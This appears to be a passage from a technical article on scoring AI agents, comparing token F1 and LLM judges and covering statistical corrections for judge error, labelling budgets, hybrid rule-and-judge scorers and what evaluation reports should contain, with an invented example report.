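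A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate and lets the evaluators decide how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.7, which gives 66 + 0.7 × (70 − 72) = 64.6%. With a poor judge, the best weight is close to 0, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, which is safer than dividing by a number close to 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and, as Fiedler notes, finds PPI++ more precise for yes/no verdicts, especially when the judge is poor.

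PPI++ also did best in Fiedler's maths test, where it estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9. In biology, it got the direction right but overstated the lead as +14.9 points instead of +4.8. None of the formulas fully corrected for such a poor judge.

Prediction-powered inference also works with F1. Evaluators can use the average F1 in place of the judge's pass rate, without choosing a pass mark. For an agent that writes full sentences, the correction would mostly add back the F1 points the agent lost for extra words.

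The labelled sample has to resemble the answers being scored. Suppose an agent gets half of its answers right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The judge then passes 60% of the answers. If the evaluators take their labels from an easier set, on which the agent is right 75% of the time, the judge also passes 75% of that set. Because the judge's pass rate there matches the agent's true accuracy, prediction-powered inference makes no correction and leaves the score at 60%, which is 10 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50%, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

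In an ordinary audit, evaluators can avoid the problem by labeling a random sample of the answers they are scoring. PPI++ with separate labels for each agent is then usually the better choice. Evaluators also need to fix the sampling plan in advance, so that earlier results do not affect which answers people label next. Most of these methods assume this, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which develops a method for cases where earlier results do affect the choice.

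### How many labels are enough

A corrected score is less certain than the judge's raw score appears to be, because the error rates are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. With *n* answers from the judge, and human labels on *r* right and *w* wrong answers, it is

[pass rate × (1 − pass rate) ÷ *n* + (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ *w* + true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ *r*] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

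The evaluators use the corrected rate in place of the unknown true rate. Suppose agents A and B each have 200 judged answers, plus labels on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. A's corrected rate is 53%, with an interval of about 37% to 70%, and B's is 60%, with an interval of 48% to 72%. B's 7-point lead could easily be chance, so the evaluators can conclude that A's original lead was unreliable, but not that B is better.

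More judge verdicts would reduce only the first term. Even with unlimited verdicts, the evaluators would need about 500 human labels per agent for a 95% interval around B's lead to exclude zero. They could get the same precision by ignoring the judge and labelling about 420 randomly chosen answers per agent.

A judge therefore has to be quite accurate before the Rogan–Gladen correction saves any labelling. If an agent is right half the time and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. When both are 90%, the correction beats human labels alone for agents with true success rates between about 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another chatbot test, AlpacaEval.

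Newer models can still have this problem. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. To address this, the study trained a second model to predict which of the judge's verdicts would match the human ones. Workplace tasks with clear correct answers should be easier to judge than chatbot preferences, but evaluators have to measure this on their own tasks.

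Lee and colleagues also mention a case in which about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 points, but this is not a useful target for most companies. The judge in that case has a specificity of 0.70 and passes 30% of answers, the same share it would pass if every answer were wrong. For an agent with a pass rate of 70%, the variance formula gives about 540 labels.

It is sensible to start by labeling about 100 answers per agent, estimating the error rates, and calculating how many more labels the decision requires. Ruling out a 20-point error in F1 takes far fewer labels than distinguishing two agents that are 3 points apart. Evaluators who reuse labels from the four-group audit have to weight them before estimating the error rates. In the 200-answer example, they would estimate the judge's sensitivity at 85% instead of 92% if they left the labels unweighted.

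### When the human labels are wrong

All of these calculations treat the human label as correct, but people make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues found nine such mistakes in their 72 Amazon cases. In each one, an expert had passed the agent's work, an automatic evaluator flagged it, and the expert then agreed that the work was wrong.

Five of the nine were database queries that had an incorrect filter but still ran and returned plausible results. In the other four, the agent calculated a measure of forecast quality but misread its direction, and reported that forecasts were well calibrated when they were consistently too low. The reviewer did not know the measure well and accepted the agent's interpretation. The nine labels are 12.5% of all cases, but they could be as many as 27% of the 33 faulty cases.

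Correcting labels in this way can make an evaluator look better than it is, because the evaluator helped determine which labels changed. The judge with the full record of actions flagged 34 cases, and 30 of them were faulty by the final labels. If it flagged all nine disputed cases and those cases had no other faults, only 21 of the 34 would have been faulty by the original labels, and its precision would have been 62% instead of 88%.

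Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the nine cases, and precision fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, which is reassuring about those cases. But every correction changed a pass to a fail after an evaluator had flagged the case, so any failure that both the expert and the evaluators missed is still labeled a pass.

A few labelling errors can badly distort a judge's measured specificity when most answers are right. Suppose an agent gives 190 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and human labellers mislabel 5% of each group. They will mark about 19 answers as wrong, but half of those will be right. A perfect judge would pass that half, so its measured specificity would be about 50%.

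In Lù and colleagues' study, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, while the GPT-4o judge matched the expert labels on 86% of all runs. The two figures cover different runs, but they suggest that some of the judge's apparent errors could be cases where experts would also disagree.

Reference answers need checking too. Ho and colleagues dropped 39 of their 200 questions because the reference answer was wrong. Dropping them made both F1 and the judges look more reliable than they would be for a company that had not checked its reference answers.

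Evaluators can use the automatic scores to find possible labelling errors, but people should decide the correct label. A second labeller should recheck every answer on which the first label, whether pass or fail, conflicts with F1 or the judge. The recheck should also include a random sample of answers on which the label and both scores agree, and the second labeller should not be able to tell the two groups apart. If the two labellers disagree, a third person can decide from the source records. Evaluators should keep the original labels and calculate error rates with both the original and corrected sets. If the judge looks accurate only with the corrected labels, they should test it on a fresh sample.

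## What to report when the scores disagree

An audit can show how often F1 and the judge are wrong, but evaluators still have to decide which score to put at the top of the report. They should decide before they see any results. If token F1 and the judge rank different agents first, a team that chooses afterwards can pick the score that favours the agent it already prefers.

### Choosing the headline score

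The best headline score depends on what the agent produces.

| What the agent produces | Headline score |
|---|---|
| A record ID, amount or date | Exact match after typed comparison |
| A list of records | Share of lists with every item right, or item F1 if someone will check the list |
| A changed record | A check of the final records, including unwanted changes |
| Free text, such as a policy explanation | A judge whose verdicts the evaluators have compared with human labels |
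| A changed record and a message | The record check and the judge's score, reported separately |

Token F1 is a poor main score for all of these tasks, but it is a useful second score because it takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer the same score. If the judge's scores rise between two evaluations and token F1 doesn't, the evaluators should check whether the judge has changed.

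Item F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the company. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of a hiring tool. A company that fears missing a strong candidate needs high recall, while one that wants to filter out unqualified applicants needs high precision. Evaluators should therefore report precision and recall alongside item F1.

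For free text, the evaluators should also decide how large an error would disqualify the judge. For example, they could reject it if its pass rate for any agent differs from the human rate by more than 5 percentage points. If it fails, they should take the headline score from the human-labelled sample.

The International Network recommends preregistration, which includes drafting the report of results before testing starts. The team can write the results table with empty cells and mark the headline rows. It should also develop the rubric and pass marks on tasks that are not in the final test. The Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the tasks for this tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 200 tasks, that would leave only 40 to 60 for the comparison, too few to tell two similar agents apart. The Network also says the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more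 than the percentage, so a company could tune on 40 tasks and test on 160.

### One combined number or two

A single combined score has advantages. A buyer has to choose one agent, and a reader who sees two scores may look only at the first. If the evaluators combine the scores themselves, they at least have to publish the weights, so other people can dispute the weights.

The weights in a combined score can decide which agent wins. Suppose agent X gets 90% of records and 60% of messages right, while agent Y gets 75% of records and 80% of messages right. With equal weights, Y leads 77.5 to 75. If records count for 60% of the total, X leads 78 to 77. Averaging F1 with a pass rate, as CRMArena-Pro does, makes the total even harder to interpret. A combined score can also hide faults in the scoring. If PolyWorkBench had not published its rule-based and judge scores separately, readers could not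 see that many of the judge's zeros may be missing scores.

One combined score with a clear meaning is the share of tasks where both the record and the message are right. Evaluators have to count it task by task, because the totals only narrow it to a range, 50% to 60% for X and 55% to 75% for Y. It is a sensible headline score if a task with only one part right is worthless. Otherwise it is better to report the two scores side by side.

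### Scores that combine rules with a judge

Evaluators can also combine fixed rules and an LLM judge in a single score. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark with 175 tasks in a simulated workplace, is an early example. It divides tasks into checkpoints and grades them with programs where possible, using a language model for outputs too unstructured for a program. The judge's errors then affect only the checkpoints it grades.

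In a looser version, the judge reviews every answer that fails the rules. This accepts correct answers with unexpected wording, but it can only add passes. The effect is visible in the 200 audited answers from the previous section, of which people would accept an estimated 66.5%.

| Method | Pass rate | Right answers passed | Wrong answers failed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | 50% | 70% | 90% | 47 |
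| Judge alone | 70% | 92% | 73% | 29 |
| F1 first, then the judge reviews the fails | 75% | 96% | 67% | 27 |
| Pass only if F1 and the judge both pass | 45% | 65% | 96% | 49 |

Using the judge as a fallback gives the fewest wrong verdicts, but it overstates the success rate more than the judge alone does, because the wrong passes from both scorers add up. The rule applied before the judge should therefore almost never pass a wrong answer. A typed exact match is one such rule.

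#### Grading list items before calculating F1

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, used a judge to calculate item F1 for lists whose items can be worded in different ways. Their 9,045 questions come from Wikipedia tables, not workplaces. The method has four steps:

1. A program extracts the numbered items from the agent's list and the reference list.
2. It measures the word overlap between every possible pair of items and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap.
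3. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether each pair matches in meaning. Any item left without a partner counts as wrong.
4. The program calculates precision, recall and F1 from the verdicts.

People graded 3,313 items from 571 answers by three models. The F1 scores from their labels correlated with the judge's at 0.965. On individual items, the judge agreed with people 92.8% of the time (kappa 0.793). A rule that accepts a pair when its word overlap is at least 0.5 did almost as well on these mostly short items, agreeing with people 89.3% of the time (kappa 0.735).

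The choice between word overlap and an LLM judge can change a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 42.3 to 40.0 when word overlap determines which items are correct, but Opus leads by 35.0 to 33.7 when the judge does.

Several errors remain. The judge may reject an item that adds a true fact because it has no source to check the fact against. An agent gets no credit for facts it writes below the list, and it loses points for a correct item missing from the reference list. The judge prompt is also too lenient for business figures. One of its examples accepts "115k" and "124k" when the correct number is "120k". An invoice total $4,000 too high could pass, so amounts still need a typed comparison.

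Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that a much smaller judge would produce nearly identical model rankings, but they tested this on answers from only one model. Four judges scored that model between 0.345 and 0.362. That 1.7-point spread is slightly larger than GPT-5.4's 1.5-point lead over Opus 4.7 in the main results (36.5 to 35.0).

#### Matching the steps of a workflow

*DRFLOW* (Khondaker, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to enterprise tasks. An agent receives a question, such as how to request new staff on a fixed budget, and has to work out the right steps for that user from synthetic company documents, emails and chats. An LLM judges which of the agent's steps match the reference steps, and these matches are used to calculate an item F1 over whole steps.

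The judge's F1 correlated at 0.883 with F1 from human labels, but the check covered only ten tasks and two agents, both built on GPT-5.2. If the correlation was computed over 20 workflows, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.72 to 0.95. The human labels are also uncertain, since all three annotators agreed on 57.2% of the 250 steps.

This F1 can also miss the detail that matters most to the user. With the same agent software, GPT-5.2 had a higher F1 than Claude Opus 4.5 (63.9 to 60.7), but Opus more often correctly resolved the conditions in a workflow, such as whose approval a particular appointment needs (47.2 to 42.8). Khondaker and colleagues report the two scores separately, so readers can see this trade-off.

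#### Aligning columns before comparing cells

Many companies use agents that turn a question into an SQL database query and return a table. A strict comparison fails a correct table if a column is headed "total_revenue" instead of "revenue". In *BADGER*, Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe a scorer they built at the analytics company Merkle to deal with this. A language model first works out which columns correspond, which column identifies each row, and how much rounding to allow. A program then compares the cells by fixed rules.

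The scorer's test set had 150 queries from financial services and retail clients, and three experts labelled each answer. The pass rates in the last column are derived from the published figures.

| Scorer | Right answers passed | Wrong answers failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the experts | | | 61% |
| Column alignment, then fixed rules | 81.5% | 93.1% | 53% |
| LLM judge alone | 98.9% | 58.6% | 77% |
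| Exact comparison of the tables | 26.1% | 100% | 16% |

The combined scorer had a kappa of 0.717 with the experts (95% interval 0.600 to 0.822), against 0.621 for the judge alone. That difference could be due to chance, but the two scorers clearly make different types of error. The judge passed 24 of the 58 wrong answers, while the combined scorer passed only 4 of them but failed 17 of the 92 right answers. A manager who wants to keep wrong figures out of a report would prefer the combined scorer, but neither scorer gives an accurate success rate without correction.

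Serrao and colleagues point out that the model may align the columns differently on another run, so evaluators need to save each alignment. The fixed rules have weaknesses too. By default, they accept numbers within 1% of each other, so $992,000 matches $1,000,000. If no column identifies the rows, the program averages only over the rows it can pair. An agent that returns just the first three rows of a ten-row table then scores 1.0, and only a separate count of unmatched rows shows that seven are missing. Merkle tested its own tool on data it cannot release, so a company should repeat the test on its own queries.

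### What the report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to tell whether a disagreement comes from the agents or from the scoring.

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| F1 | Whether it counts words or items, how the program extracts and normalises answers, and how it averages across tasks |
| Judge | Model and version, full prompt, rubric, settings and pass mark |
| What the judge saw | The reference answer, tool outputs, final records, or only the reply |
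| Results | Both scores for each agent system and task type, with 95% intervals and the number of runs |
| Disagreement table | For each system, how many answers pass under both scores, only one, or neither |
| Rank reversals | Each pair of systems that changes order, with an interval for the gap on each score |
| Human audit | How the evaluators chose the sample, who labelled it, and each score's error rates for each system |
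| Missing verdicts | How many verdicts were missing or unreadable for each system, and how the evaluators counted them |

Missing answers can change which model ranks higher, even in a careful study. The human check in *ListQA* covers 200 answers from GPT-5.4 but only 180 from Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps because the other 20 contained no list items to grade. Opus has the higher human F1 on the graded answers, 0.374 to 0.349. If the 20 missing answers counted as zeros, Opus's F1 would be 0.337 and GPT-5.4 would lead.

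Published guidance covers much of this list. The International Network recommends that evaluators validate a judge against human labels on a representative sample, report uncertainty, and keep the judge's logs, model versions, prompts and scoring settings. It also recommends the same rubric and grader for every model. The guidance formally excludes agent tests, but the Network considers many of its practices applicable to them.

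The Network builds on a January 2026 draft from NIST, which covers agent systems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to consider publishing item-level results as well as totals. With item-level results for both scores, readers can build the disagreement table themselves. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. NIST has published a separate statistical method for uncertainty, AI 800-3, which it demonstrated on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

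The Princeton researchers want reports to show how results vary between runs. A company can send tasks to staff if the agent fails the same ones every time, but it can't predict which tasks need checking if the failures change with each run. The researchers also recommend stating whether a person will supervise the agent, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system that acts alone.

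The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers the benchmark itself as well as the scoring. It can also be useful to report the score of an agent that does nothing, because empty responses passed some of τ-bench's airline tasks.

The International Network advises evaluators to weigh an LLM judge against a rule-based grader when they design the test. The main gap in this advice is that it does not ask them to run both and report where the scores conflict. A team could follow it, publish one score, and never discover that the other reverses the ranking.

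### A model report

In this invented report, two agents each attempted the same 600 tasks once: 200 record lookups, 200 policy questions and 200 refund requests. The judge was from a different model family than either agent and saw the correct answer or the final records. Three of its verdicts were unreadable at first, but all were readable after a rerun. The evaluators chose the headline scores in advance and calculated the intervals task by task.

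| Task type | Score | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record lookups | Every record ID right (headline) | 84% | 70% | +14 (7 to 21) |
| Record lookups | Item F1 | 0.92 | 0.83 | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |
| Record lookups | Judge | 86% | 73% | +13 (6 to 20) |
| Policy questions | Judge (headline) | 78% | 73% | +5 (−2 to 12) |
| Policy questions | Token F1 | 0.34 | 0.47 | −0.13 (−0.17 to −0.09) |
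| Policy questions | Human audit of 100 tasks | 75% | 72% | +3 (−7 to 13) |
| Refund requests | Refund recorded correctly (headline) | 92% | 81% | +11 (5 to 17) |
| Refund requests | Judge's verdict on the message (headline) | 70% | 85% | −15 (−22 to −8) |
| Refund requests | Human audit of 100 messages | 71% | 84% | −13 (−23 to −3) |
| Refund requests | Record and message both right | 65% | 70% | −5 (−13 to 3) |

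**The order holds.** On record lookups, all three scores put A first and no interval includes zero. The evaluators can write:

> Agent A is better at record lookups. It returned a complete and correct list for 84% of requests, compared with 70% for agent B. A also has the higher item F1 and judge scores. About one in six of A's lists has an error, so staff should check each list before acting on it.

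**The order is unresolved.** On policy questions, token F1 puts B clearly ahead, while the judge puts A slightly ahead. With an F1 pass mark of 0.40, also chosen in advance, the disagreement table shows where the two scores differ:

| | Both pass | Only the judge passes | Only F1 passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 58 | 98 | 4 | 40 |
| Agent B | 104 | 42 | 12 | 42 |

Nearly half of A's answers pass only with the judge. The audit included 49 of these, and people accepted 45, so F1 is usually the score that is wrong about them. A writes much longer answers than B. After a model shortened all the answers, token F1 was 0.50 for A and 0.49 for B. This removes the evidence that B is better, but it does not show that A is, because the intervals for the judge and the audit both include zero. The report should say so:

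> This test does not show which agent answers policy questions better. People accepted 75% of agent A's answers and 72% of agent B's, but the true difference could favour either agent. B scored higher on token F1 mainly because its answers were shorter.

More testing may not be worthwhile. If people give the two agents different verdicts on 27% of tasks, as they did in the audit, confirming a 3-point lead would take about 1,150 labelled tasks.

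**The order depends on what the user values.** On refund requests, the record check and the judge rank the agents in opposite orders, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The audit supports the judge's verdict on the messages. Neither score is wrong, because they measure different parts of the job:

Agent A records refunds correctly more often (92% vs. 81%), and agent B writes better messages to customers (85% vs. 70%). A suits a company that lets the agent issue refunds but has staff check its messages, while B suits a company whose staff approve every refund but don't check the messages.

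A company that checks neither the refunds nor the messages can compare the cost of each agent's mistakes. Per 100 requests, A makes 8 refund errors and writes 30 poor messages, while B makes 19 refund errors and writes 15 poor messages. If a refund error costs $20 to fix and a poor message costs $5, A's mistakes cost $310 and B's cost $455. At these error rates, A's mistakes cost less whenever a refund error costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a poor message.
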